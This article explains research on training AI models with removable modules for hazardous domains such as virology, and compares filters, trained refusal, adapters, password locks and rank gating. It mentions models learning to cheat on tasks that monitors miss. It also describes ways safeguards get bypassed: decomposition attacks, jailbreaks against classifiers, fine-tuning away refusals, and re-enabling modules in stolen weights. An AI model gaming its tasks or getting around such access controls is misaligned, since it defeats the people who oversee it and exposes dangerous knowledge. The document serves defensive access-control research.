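# AI models with switchable dangerous-capability modules, and who controls the switch

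## What is a switchable capability module, and why build one?

A switchable capability module is a group of weights, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, that a developer sets aside for one hazardous domain such as virology or offensive cybersecurity. The developer can turn the module off, or delete it, without retraining the rest of the model. One model could then serve all users, with the virology module turned on only for a vaccine laboratory.

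The idea is still at the research stage. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built experimental models of this kind using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Most of them work at the firm AE Studio, which collaborated with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. A switch is whatever determines whether a given user can reach a dangerous skill, and the restricted models on sale today use a different kind from GRAM's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are one underlying model with different filters around it.

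Both arrangements respond to a problem older than AI. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, trace the dilemma to the fact that the same research can be used for harm as well as good. *Dual-use decision making* dates the dilemma's entry into policy debates to 2001, when Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse they exposed to it. The work might have helped control rodent plagues, but poxviruses are genetically similar, and someone could have tried the same modification on a virus that infects people.

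With a language model, the dilemma arises over individual questions rather than journal articles. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system need the answer, and the wording of the question doesn't help tell them apart. An attacker can also split a request that a model would refuse into a series of such ordinary-looking questions, a technique called a decomposition attack.

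Caution also hinders beneficial work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company still launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August 2026 it loosened the filters and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, but wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If all users get the same capabilities, the model will be too dangerous for some users to have or too weak for others, and often both.

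### How a model stores a skill

A language model is in effect a very large formula. It takes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers in the formula are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. This set of directions is the gradient, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to follow it. Over many steps, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and skills, because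 all of them help to predict text. A model trained on virology papers learns virology because it helps predict the text of those papers, just as spelling does. Pretraining is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a much smaller collection of text than it was first trained on. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. Other people can use it to remove those refusals or to teach a model something its developer left out.

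Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A list of numbers represents each token, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the representation of a pronoun can draw on the noun it stands for. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, processes each token separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

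An MLP neuron adds one fixed list of numbers to the running total, scaled by how strongly the current text activates the neuron (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Removing the neuron removes that addition while the rest of the layer still runs, so the MLP block is a convenient place for a removable part. The modules that Roland and colleagues build are extra neurons in every MLP block, grouped by hazardous domain. The rest of the model, which is always active, is the core.

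### Four places for the switch

A developer who wants to keep a skill from some users can put the switch around the model, in its trained behaviour, in its weights, or in the choice of which model to serve.

Filters are separate, usually smaller AI systems, known as classifiers, that screen requests to a model and its answers. When one of them flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. But the stronger model still has the dangerous skill, so a user whose request gets past the classifier can make full use of it. How often that happens depends on the filters, which can be good. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short initial test. Wybitul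 points out that a filter has to be fast, which tends to make it less capable than the model it guards, and that attackers can exploit this gap.

Trained refusal uses fine-tuning to teach the model to decline dangerous requests, but the capability remains in the weights. The model can judge whether a request is legitimate only from what the user has typed, so a user with a convincing false story may still get access to the full capability.

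A removable module changes which capabilities a user can reach. The provider turns the module off by ablating it, which means leaving its contribution out of the computation. The user can still draw on the core, including whatever it can infer about virology from ordinary biology. If the separation worked, the remaining weights do not contain specialist virology, so a clever prompt cannot bring it out. However, Roland and colleagues concede that where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

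Training separate models is the most direct way to avoid extraction. The developer removes the hazardous text before training (data filtering), so the restricted user gets a model that was never trained on it. That user can obtain only the hazardous knowledge they can piece together from the other text or supply in the prompt. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard for access control. The obstacle is cost, since every combination of skills needs its own training run.

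Training one full model and removing the skill afterwards, known as unlearning, would be far cheaper than training many filtered models. Researchers have developed many unlearning techniques, but their record is poor. Shone and Dunlap tested several on cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the hazardous facts without removing them. This is why researchers are interested in modules, which separate the knowledge while the model is still learning it and are meant to reproduce the behaviour of many filtered models for the cost of training one.

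### Sixteen profiles from one model

Suppose a developer builds a model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. These are the domains that Roland and colleagues used in their more realistic experiments. In each layer, the output of the MLP block is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + m₃ · nuclear(x) + m₄ · code(x)

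Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, and each m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The core has no multiplier because it always runs. The four modules switch on or off independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Each combination is a capability profile, the set of domains switched on for one user or deployment. Data filtering would need 16 training runs to cover them all. The experiments tested only some of these profiles. The main comparison covered five, and a further test turned on all four modules.

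The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, can guide the choice among such profiles. Each user gets only the permissions the job requires, so that a stolen password or a mistaken approval does limited damage. A member of the public who wants help with essays and household accounts would get the core alone. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would get virology, with the other three modules off. A security team defending its company's own software would get the cybersecurity and specialised-code modules, but not virology or nuclear physics. In a commercial version, the specialised-code module might cover the company's private codebase.

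Most people would notice little difference. Wybitul estimated that a deliberately crude scheme, which required verification for every query related to pathogens, would affect 0.85% of queries.

Filters can also produce profiles of this sort. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also planned a programme for biologists that would use filters alone, lifting the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones. Roland and colleagues therefore understate what filters can do when they criticise existing tiered access as coarse, on the ground that a user gets either every capability of a model or a weaker model across the board. The better argument for modules is that a filter only blocks access to a skill the model still has, while ablating a module should remove most of the skill.

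A module also doesn't solve the dual-use problem within its own domain. A laboratory with the virology module switched on has access to the knowledge to weaken a virus for a vaccine and, very probably, much of the knowledge to make one more dangerous, so someone still has to decide whether to trust the laboratory.

### Four adversaries

How much a module adds depends on who is trying to get around it, and four kinds of adversary matter here.

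A query-only user can send text to the model and read the replies, but cannot alter the weights or the software around them. Such a user may invent credentials, disguise a request or spread it over several conversations. Filters and refusal training mainly address this kind of adversary. The case for a module is weakest here, because well-made filters may already be enough.

A fine-tuning customer pays the provider to continue training the model on the customer's own examples. The provider runs the training and hosts the result, so the customer never has the model file. This training can make the model refuse less often, and it might rebuild a skill that the core lacks. As a defence, the provider can still inspect the training examples and filter the model's answers.

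A weight holder has a copy of the model file, either because the developer published it or because somebody stole it. The holder can run the model without filters and train away its refusals. Turning off a virology module doesn't help either if it stays in the file, because the holder can turn it back on by changing a 0 to a 1. Roland and colleagues therefore suggest that developers delete such modules before an open release, which would force the holder to teach the model the skill again from outside material. They tested this attack with a modest opponent who had 512 passages of text, about half a million tokens, for each domain. They expect larger efforts to partly recover the skill even in models that never saw the hazardous data.

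The last adversary is an insider or a state with power over the provider. An employee who controls the serving system can turn the module on without having to defeat the switch, and a module may make this easier by reducing the job to one setting. A government can compel the provider to turn a capability on for its own agencies or off for other people. This is a practical possibility, as Quartz (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down in June 2026 following a government export-control directive, only days after their launch. The design of the weights offers little protection against such adversaries unless the developer has deleted the module from every copy or never trained it.

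## How is a model trained so that a dangerous skill sits in a removable part?

In ordinary training, every passage of text can change every weight. A virology paper changes the same weights as a recipe or a court judgment, so knowledge of virology ends up spread through the network, and a developer who wants to remove it has to find it first. With gradient routing, the developer avoids this search by choosing before training which weights will hold the virology knowledge. Labels on the text then determine which weights each passage can change.

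The method has had three main versions since 2024. Alex Cloud, now at Anthropic, co-wrote the papers on all three, so most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

### Gradient routing

Training software calculates the gradient by backpropagation. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, measuring how much each number contributed to the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask along the way, with a different mask for different text. In its simplest form, the rule for a single weight is:

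change in weight = − learning rate × mask × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops the passage from changing the weight. The mask affects only learning, so the model still uses all its weights to predict every passage, including weights that the passage will not change.

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a method for removing a skill, which they call expand, route, ablate. The developer first expands the model by adding new neurons, with random weights, to chosen layers. During training, the software routes learning from hazardous text to the new neurons by lowering the original neurons' learning rate on that text. Sometimes the rate is set below zero, which pushes the original neurons away from the skill. Ordinary text trains the whole model. Finally, the developer ablates (deletes) the new neurons and briefly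 trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters (weights). They chose 20 tokens, among them "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did more harm than they wanted, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two virology passages to see whether the skill would return. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. The virology figure barely changed when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had held more than those words.

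The experiment showed that routing could work on a language model, but the ablated model needed repair before it was usable. Cloud and colleagues also reported that the results depended heavily on which text they routed, which part of the model they routed it to and how strong they made the masks.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the mask's position. An MLP block has two tables of weights. The first determines how strongly each neuron responds to a token, and the second holds the numbers each neuron adds to the running total. Cloud and colleagues had masked the neurons' activations, which lie between the two tables. A zero there stops hazardous text from changing the first table but not the second. The zero also blocks the gradient from passing through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts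 those layers' updates.

In Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the training software calculates the whole gradient but, before updating the weights, discards the part for those that should not learn from the hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues applied this in every layer, setting aside attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention) as well as MLP neurons for the removable part. In their Wikipedia experiment, which treated biology as the hazardous domain, the removable part had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

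They also trained the rest of the model to manage without the removable part. SGTM sorts the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the removable weights.
- Text that is confidently labelled as ordinary passes through the model with the removable weights set to zero, so the remaining weights learn to predict it on their own.
- All other text trains the whole model in the normal way. In the Wikipedia experiment this group contained 90% of the non-biology articles.

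This made removal cleaner, but SGTM was designed mainly to delete a skill permanently. A switchable skill must also work well when it is on, and the standard version did poorly at this. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model predicted biology text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change some of the shared weights too, the figure rose to 70%, but removal became somewhat weaker.

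### GRAM's training rule

GRAM, which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, makes that compromise adjustable and extends the method from one removable part to several. The domains share a core, which contains the attention layers, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and an MLP block that is usually as large as an ordinary model's. GRAM's modules are about 10% of the width of that MLP block, compared with less than 2% in the SGTM experiment.

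With any number of modules, the layer formula given earlier becomes:

output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the modules", and each mᵢ is again 1 (on) or 0 (off). Each module is a small MLP block of its own:

moduleᵢ(x) = Downᵢ · f(Upᵢ · x)

Up and Down are the two tables of weights, and f is a simple function that sets how strongly each neuron fires. A module that is off adds nothing to the output, so changing its weights would not affect the loss. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it learns nothing from that batch.

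The developer labels the text by domain before training. For each batch, the label determines which parts of the model the software uses to make the prediction (the forward pass) and which parts it then updates (the backward pass).

| Text in the batch | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The core, sometimes joined by one module chosen at random | Updates the core and the random module, if there is one |
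| Hazardous domain i | The core and module i | Always updates module i, and sometimes the core |

The core and each module have separate optimisers, the routines that turn gradients into changes in weights. Common optimisers carry over some momentum from earlier batches, so a weight can keep changing even when its current gradient is zero. With separate optimisers, the software can leave a whole part of the model unchanged.

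### The three settings

The two uses of "sometimes" in the table are probabilities that the developer sets. A third setting determines how often each hazardous domain comes up. Roland and colleagues measure the effects with the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that a normal model needed to predict a domain's text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.7 on virology means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the normal model did 70% of the way through training. With a good switch, the ratio is near 1 when the module is on and much lower when it is off.

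Roland and colleagues use the term **auxiliary spread** for how often hazardous text may update the core. They tested different settings on a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics, such as alien encounters, standing in for hazardous domains. At 0, the core never learned from those topics. The compute ratio was 0.69 on topics whose module was off, but only 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.90 on ordinary stories. At 1, the core learned from every batch on those topics. The ratio rose to 1.04 on topics whose module was on and 0.97 on ordinary stories, but it also rose to 0.89 on topics whose module was off. Raising the setting lets the core learn general lessons from hazardous text, such as grammar and vocabulary, but raising it too far also puts the hazardous knowledge back into the core.

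Public summaries of GRAM tend to describe only the zero setting, in which hazardous batches never update the general weights. Anthropic's summary says in its main text that these weights are "temporarily frozen" while the model learns from virology, and AE Studio's newsletter says that the knowledge "never gets absorbed into the model's general weights". But the 800-million-parameter experiment used a setting of 0.5, so half of the hazardous batches still updated the general weights. A blog post by Roland and colleagues is more accurate. It says that training only sometimes freezes the general weights, and so updates them less often than the module.

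Data filtering keeps labelled virology text out of training, so the procedure itself gives some assurance that the model hasn't learned specialist virology. GRAM's core learns from half of the virology batches, so it may have picked up some of that knowledge, and only testing can show how much. A developer can therefore promise less about GRAM's core from the training procedure alone, even where the two methods score alike.

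Core robustness is the setting that controls how often a random module is active on ordinary text during training. It addresses the damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair after ablation. Users will have different modules on, and ordinary tasks should work equally well for all of them. At 0, the modules are never active on ordinary text during training, so turning one on later interferes with performance. In the children's stories, the compute ratio on ordinary text was then 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, some module was active on every ordinary batch, so the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio with all of them off fell to 0.79. Higher settings also weakened the modules in their own domains, where the ratio fell from 1.05 to 0.92 as the setting rose from 0 to 1.

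A domain's sampling rate sets how often training draws on it, and a rate of 1 matches the domain's share of the text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each domain supplied only 0.25% of the text, and Roland and colleagues used a rate of 3, or 4 for specialised code, to offset a side effect of their training software. To save memory, such software usually splits a large batch into small pieces, adds up their gradients and then makes a single update. In most of the GRAM runs, all the pieces behind one update had to follow the same routing, and the modules turned out weaker than they should have been. Roland and colleagues suspect that ordinary text was diluting the modules' updates, but they have not confirmed this.

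A later version of the software lets each piece follow its own routing. If a piece should not change a module, the software runs that module on a detached copy of its weights, which gives the same output but passes no gradient back to the original. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, with the sampling value at 1, the new procedure raised the compute ratio for domains that were on from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for domains that were off stayed at about 0.7. This suggests that the heavy sampling was unnecessary. Heavy sampling can also make a module stronger than intended, as happened with the virology module in the 5-billion-parameter run, which combined the new procedure with the old sampling values. Since the training budget is fixed, extra hazardous batches also displace ordinary text.

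Roland and colleagues suggest letting hazardous text update the core 30% to 50% of the time, and activating a random module on 20% to 50% of ordinary batches. These ranges come from the small model trained on children's stories, and nobody has shown that they suit a model of commercial size.

### One virology batch, step by step

The 800-million-parameter model has 24 layers and represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers. In each layer, the core's MLP block has 6,400 neurons and each module has 640. A module's two tables have 1,600 × 640 weights each, so its size is:

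2 × 1,600 × 640 = 2,048,000 weights per layer

2,048,000 × 24 layers ≈ 49.2 million weights in total

The core's MLP blocks have about 492 million weights, ten times as many as one module. The four modules together add 197 million weights to the file, but when only virology is switched on, the model uses just one of them in its computation.

Suppose the next batch carries the label "virology" and contains a passage about HSV-1, a herpes virus. The model has reached the word "HSV-1" and has to predict the next one, which is "latency", the virus's dormant state. In each layer, the following happens:

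1. The 1,600 numbers for the current token enter the MLP part of the layer. The core expands them to 6,400 neuron activations and then turns those back into 1,600 numbers.
2. The virology module receives the same 1,600 numbers, passes them through its own 640 neurons and also returns 1,600 numbers. The other three modules are off.
3. The layer adds the two results together, number by number, and adds their sum to the running total that goes on to the next layer.

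If the model ends up giving "latency" a low probability, the loss is high, and backpropagation works out how each active weight should change.

The software always updates the virology module, including its two million weights in this layer. At random, half of the time, it also updates the core, including the core's attention layers and the 20 million weights of its MLP block in this layer. Otherwise it leaves the core unchanged. The modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code stay the same in either case.

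When the provider later turns the virology module off, the layer skips step 2 and passes on only the core's 1,600 numbers. The core was trained to work this way, because no module was active on 80% of the ordinary batches.

Such virology batches are rare. Each batch has 672 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 690,000 tokens, and the whole run has about 16 billion. Even with triple sampling, virology accounts for roughly 175 of about 23,000 updates, and the core learns from about half of those. The virology module is also randomly paired with the core on one ordinary batch in twenty, giving it more than 1,100 updates on ordinary text. By this arithmetic, the module learns from ordinary text about six times as often as from virology, so a higher core-robustness setting could weaken its specialisation.

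### Hazardous text that nobody labelled

All this depends on the labels, and nobody can label a full training set perfectly. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier by O'Brien and colleagues that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A stricter classifier would flag less harmless text but miss more hazardous text. With data filtering, every missed document goes into the training set, and the model learns from it as it does from any other.

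Roland and colleagues therefore tested GRAM with half of the labels removed. They added a rule that, on unlabelled text, the core and all the modules take part in the prediction and training updates them all. They also had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP block. Turning the modules off still removed considerably more of the hazardous knowledge than data filtering did with the same incomplete labels, even though the rule could have spread that knowledge throughout the model.

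The proposed explanation is called absorption. As Cloud and colleagues first described it, training on labelled text first creates useful features in the removable part, such as neurons that respond to viral genes. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled virology papers and help to predict them. This leaves a smaller error, so training does less to develop the same features in the rest of the network. The module may also become better at virology and take on still more of the learning. Absorption could help to explain why GRAM can let hazardous text update the core half of the time, since the module is active on those batches too.

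Test results for an older design called DEMix fit this explanation. DEMix gives each domain its own block of neurons, but only one block per layer is active at a time. According to the blog post *Gradient Routing*, the block trained on labelled hazardous text takes no part in predicting the unlabelled text, so it cannot absorb anything from it. In tests by Cloud and colleagues, DEMix failed to remove the skill once some labels were missing.

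Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the domain to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, but the remaining weights learned only about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. The researchers then ran test stories, without any masks, through a model trained with complete labels and compared the size of the gradient in each part, relative to the size of its weights. For Spanish stories, the gradient was concentrated mainly in the removable weights, as absorption predicts. But the remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that Spanish had stopped affecting them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

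A newer experiment makes the explanation less certain. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the method on finished models of up to 32 billion parameters, to stop them from learning to cheat on tasks when the monitor missed some of the cheating. They distinguish two effects. In the first, which they call inoculation, the removable part may already predict the unflagged cheating well, which leaves little error for any weight to learn from. In the second, it may take a larger share of whatever learning remains. They reserve the word absorption for this second effect, although the account by Cloud and colleagues is closer to inoculation. In their exploratory tests on small tasks, the gradients separated less strongly between the two parts than Shilov and colleagues had reported, and Ward, Hu and colleagues describe their evidence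 for absorption as weak.

Roland and colleagues have not tested the explanation directly either. They infer absorption from the result with half of the labels missing, and list it among their open questions. They also removed labels regardless of what the text contained, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of hazardous text, such as work in an unfamiliar subfield or informal laboratory notes. If the features the module learned from labelled text don't help with the missed kind, the module may absorb little of it, and the core could learn it instead.

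## What other designs put the switch inside the model, and do several switches combine?

With GRAM, the developer has to choose the hazardous domains before pretraining. Other designs also put the switch inside the model, and developers can add some of them after training. The designs differ in where the hazardous skill sits, which affects what happens when one user needs several switches set at once and when several users share their answers.

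### One adapter per domain

In the closest rival to GRAM, the developer uses data filtering to train a base model, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each hazardous domain. The add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter changes it to:

W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. B has as many columns as A has rows, and this number, called the rank, limits how many independent changes the adapter can make. If W has 1,600 × 6,400 weights, an adapter of rank 128 has 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) ≈ 1 million weights, a tenth as many as W.

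Unlike GRAM's core, this model gives the same assurance as data filtering when its adapters are off. In the 800-million-parameter experiment by Roland and colleagues, the adapters also scored about as well as GRAM at both keeping wanted domains and removing unwanted ones. Roland and colleagues had claimed a clearer advantage over LoRA in an abstract for an earlier version of the work, which used experts as the removable parts.

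Like data filtering, adapters work less well when labels are missing. With half of the labels missing, the compute ratio on removed domains was 0.85 for adapters and 0.60 for GRAM. The experiment may also have made adapters look better than they would with more data, because each domain had only about 40 million tokens and a low-rank adapter may not have the capacity to learn much more.

Other researchers use adapters to protect private records. *SEQR* (2025) describes a system called AdapterSwap, which stores separate bodies of data in separate adapters and loads only the ones a user is allowed to access. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes two kinds of adapter for an organisation's data, one trained on the raw records and the other on a masked or blurred copy. Neither approach would control access to virology knowledge in an ordinary base model, because the model learned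 the subject in pretraining.

### Separate experts

DEMix, an older design with a separate block of neurons for each domain, has no MLP core that runs for all users. In the children's-story tests by Roland and colleagues, its compute ratio was only 0.25 on ordinary stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Each block had to relearn basic English from its own share of the text, which was small for the special topics. DEMix also scored low on the topics that were switched off, but only because it had learned little overall.

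DEMix is a form of mixture-of-experts model. In the usual form, each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce a virology expert that a provider could find and turn off. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) studied two models of the usual form, one fact at a time. It reports that most of the experts it linked to a question were unique to that question and scattered across the layers. Turning off the linked experts had a 40% success rate, and there were signs that other experts held the same knowledge.

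Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, made experts removable by training each one separately. They started with a public 7-billion-parameter model and seven restricted text collections, such as news and Reddit posts. For each collection, they placed a copy of the public MLP blocks beside the originals, froze everything except the copy and its router entry, and trained on that collection alone. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token.

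Training on a collection changes only the weights of its own expert, so leaving out that expert removes what the model learned from the collection. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. On a set of nine multiple-choice tests, the combined model scored 70.8, compared with 68.7 for the public model and less than that for every restricted expert used alone.

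FlexOlmo was designed to let the owners of text withdraw it. To use it for hazardous skills, a developer would first have to filter the public model's training data, as with LoRA. FlexOlmo's experts are also full-sized, and a version with three of them active needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. A GRAM module, by contrast, adds about a tenth to the width of each MLP block.

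### Masks for single facts

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made the removable unit as small as one Wikipedia article. Each MLP block in their model has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and 8,000 others called sinks. The article's title seeds a random-number generator, which picks 100 sinks to run with that article. A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sinks, because training on other articles keeps changing the shared neurons. The shared neurons store facts that many articles repeat.

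Researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million articles. To switch off an article, the software uses the sinks of the most similar article instead. The model then lost most of the facts found only in that article, but kept those that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the article behaved in much the same way.

This precision is a disadvantage for controlling a hazardous skill. If many virology papers describe the same technique, it counts as shared knowledge and remains when any one paper is removed. The developer would therefore have to define virology as a single source before training. A second experiment suggests this can work. Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks off, the model showed no more knowledge of the books than a model that had never been trained on them, even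 when the researchers searched for prompts that would extract the text. The researchers have not tested models larger than one billion parameters, and removing knowledge that does not match a predefined source remains an open problem.

Permanent deletion is harder to combine than temporary masking. Two articles share 1.25 of their 100 sinks on average, so deleting one article's sinks does little harm to another's. But each article's sinks are a random selection from a pool of 8,000, and deleting those of about 370 articles would remove 99% of the pool. A developer who wants to delete a whole field before publishing the weights therefore can't do it article by article.

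### Passwords and locks

A password-locked model keeps the skill in its weights but is trained to hide it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to test elicitation, which means finding out the best a model can do. They fine-tuned a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

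On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance without the password. Fine-tuning that unlocked one skill could also unlock skills locked under other passwords.

*SudoLM* (2024) applies the idea to access control. Its model draws on privileged knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key, and otherwise refuses. *Locket* (2025) reverses the usual adapter scheme. The base model has every skill, each adapter teaches it to refuse one of them, and a customer with permission for one feature gets the adapters that lock all the others. When the researchers simply merged several locks, the refusals reinforced one another until the model answered every prompt with a string of apologies. They fixed this by capping the merged adapters' strength in each layer at that of the strongest single adapter. The locks are still a form of trained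 refusal, even when they work together.

### Rank gating

Rank gating reduces what a finished model can compute, by degrees. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, replace selected tables of weights with products of two smaller tables, much like those in a LoRA adapter. Here, though, the product stands in for the original table:

W ≈ BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Each a is a row of A, which measures one pattern in the incoming numbers. Each b is a column of B, a fixed list of numbers that the term adds to the output in proportion to that measurement. The provider chooses a level g, and the software keeps only the first g terms:

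W(g) = b₁a₁ + … + b_g a_g

A higher level includes all the terms of a lower one, so lowering the level can only shrink the range of computations the model can perform. Rauba and colleagues call the level a privilege and the result a least-privilege language model.

Cutting terms from an ordinary model ruins it, so the researchers first fine-tune the new tables. Each training step calculates the loss once with all the terms and once at a randomly chosen lower level, then adjusts the tables to reduce both losses. This teaches the model to produce sensible text at every level.

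A deployed system would have a monitor to collect information about each request, an allocator to choose the privilege level, and an enforcer to apply it. Some of the allocators that Rauba and colleagues tested start at a low level and raise it when the model is uncertain. This sensibly avoids using more of the model than a task needs, but it would control hazards poorly, because asking a difficult virology question would raise the user's privilege level. For access control, the allocator would have to consider who is asking.

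Rauba and colleagues also lowered the level of selected tables in a model with half a billion parameters. They found settings that reduced its scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. They warn that users may be able to recover a suppressed skill through prompting or fine-tuning, and that a provider could use the same controls for hidden censorship.

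### Meets and joins

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, developed rank gating into a system with a separate profile for each user. Each adjustable table is a coordinate, and a profile sets a level for every coordinate. Suppose there are only two coordinates, each with levels from 1 to 10:

| Profile | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology restricted | 3 | 8 |
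| Chemistry restricted | 9 | 4 |
| Meet (the lower level at each coordinate) | 3 | 4 |
| Join (the higher level at each coordinate) | 9 | 8 |

When two profiles both restrict a user, the user gets their meet, which is the most permissive profile that respects both. Their join is the least permissive profile that includes everything either one can compute. It represents what two users, one with each profile, can reach by pooling their answers. A set of profiles in which every pair has a meet and a join is called a lattice. GRAM's profiles also form a lattice, with one coordinate per module that is either off or on.

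The meet of two profiles may give the user more hazardous skill than either profile would, even though it can compute no more than either. Vanagas and colleagues prove that restrictions remain effective when combined if lowering a level never improves the model's answers. But when they lowered one coordinate at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. Whether a given combination works therefore has to be tested experimentally.

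### What happened on Qwen3-1.7B

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. Each layer has three MLP tables, which makes 84 coordinates. Ten levels per coordinate give 10⁸⁴ possible profiles, so the researchers measured the effects of single changes and then searched combinations of the most promising ones.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for it. They also designed the search to preserve scores on ordinary exam questions, both in neighbouring subjects such as college biology and in distant ones such as philosophy. An acceptable profile could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by at most 10%. Before starting, they split the questions in half, using one half for the search and the other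 for the results below.

| Profile | Biology points lost | Chemistry points lost | Cybersecurity points lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 1.10× |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.18× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 1.37× |

At full privilege, the model scored 40.1 points above chance in biology, 22.8 in chemistry and 16.6 in cybersecurity. The biology profile therefore left more than 90% of the measured biology knowledge in place, and it lowered chemistry scores more than biology scores. The method looked far stronger on the half of the questions that the search had seen, where the biology profile removed 7.5 points and the chemistry profile removed 16.0. On the held-out half, the chemistry profile removed only 5.3.

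The restrictions kept roughly the same strength when combined. Across 180 comparisons between a combined profile and one of its component profiles, the combination suppressed the hazardous domain less in 35, but never by more than 2.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The paper's subtitle, *Security Composes, Utility Does Not*, is a generous summary, because the restrictions were weak to begin with.

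Useful skills fared worse. Vanagas and colleagues repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, another model of the same size. No single profile changed the scores in distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1 points.

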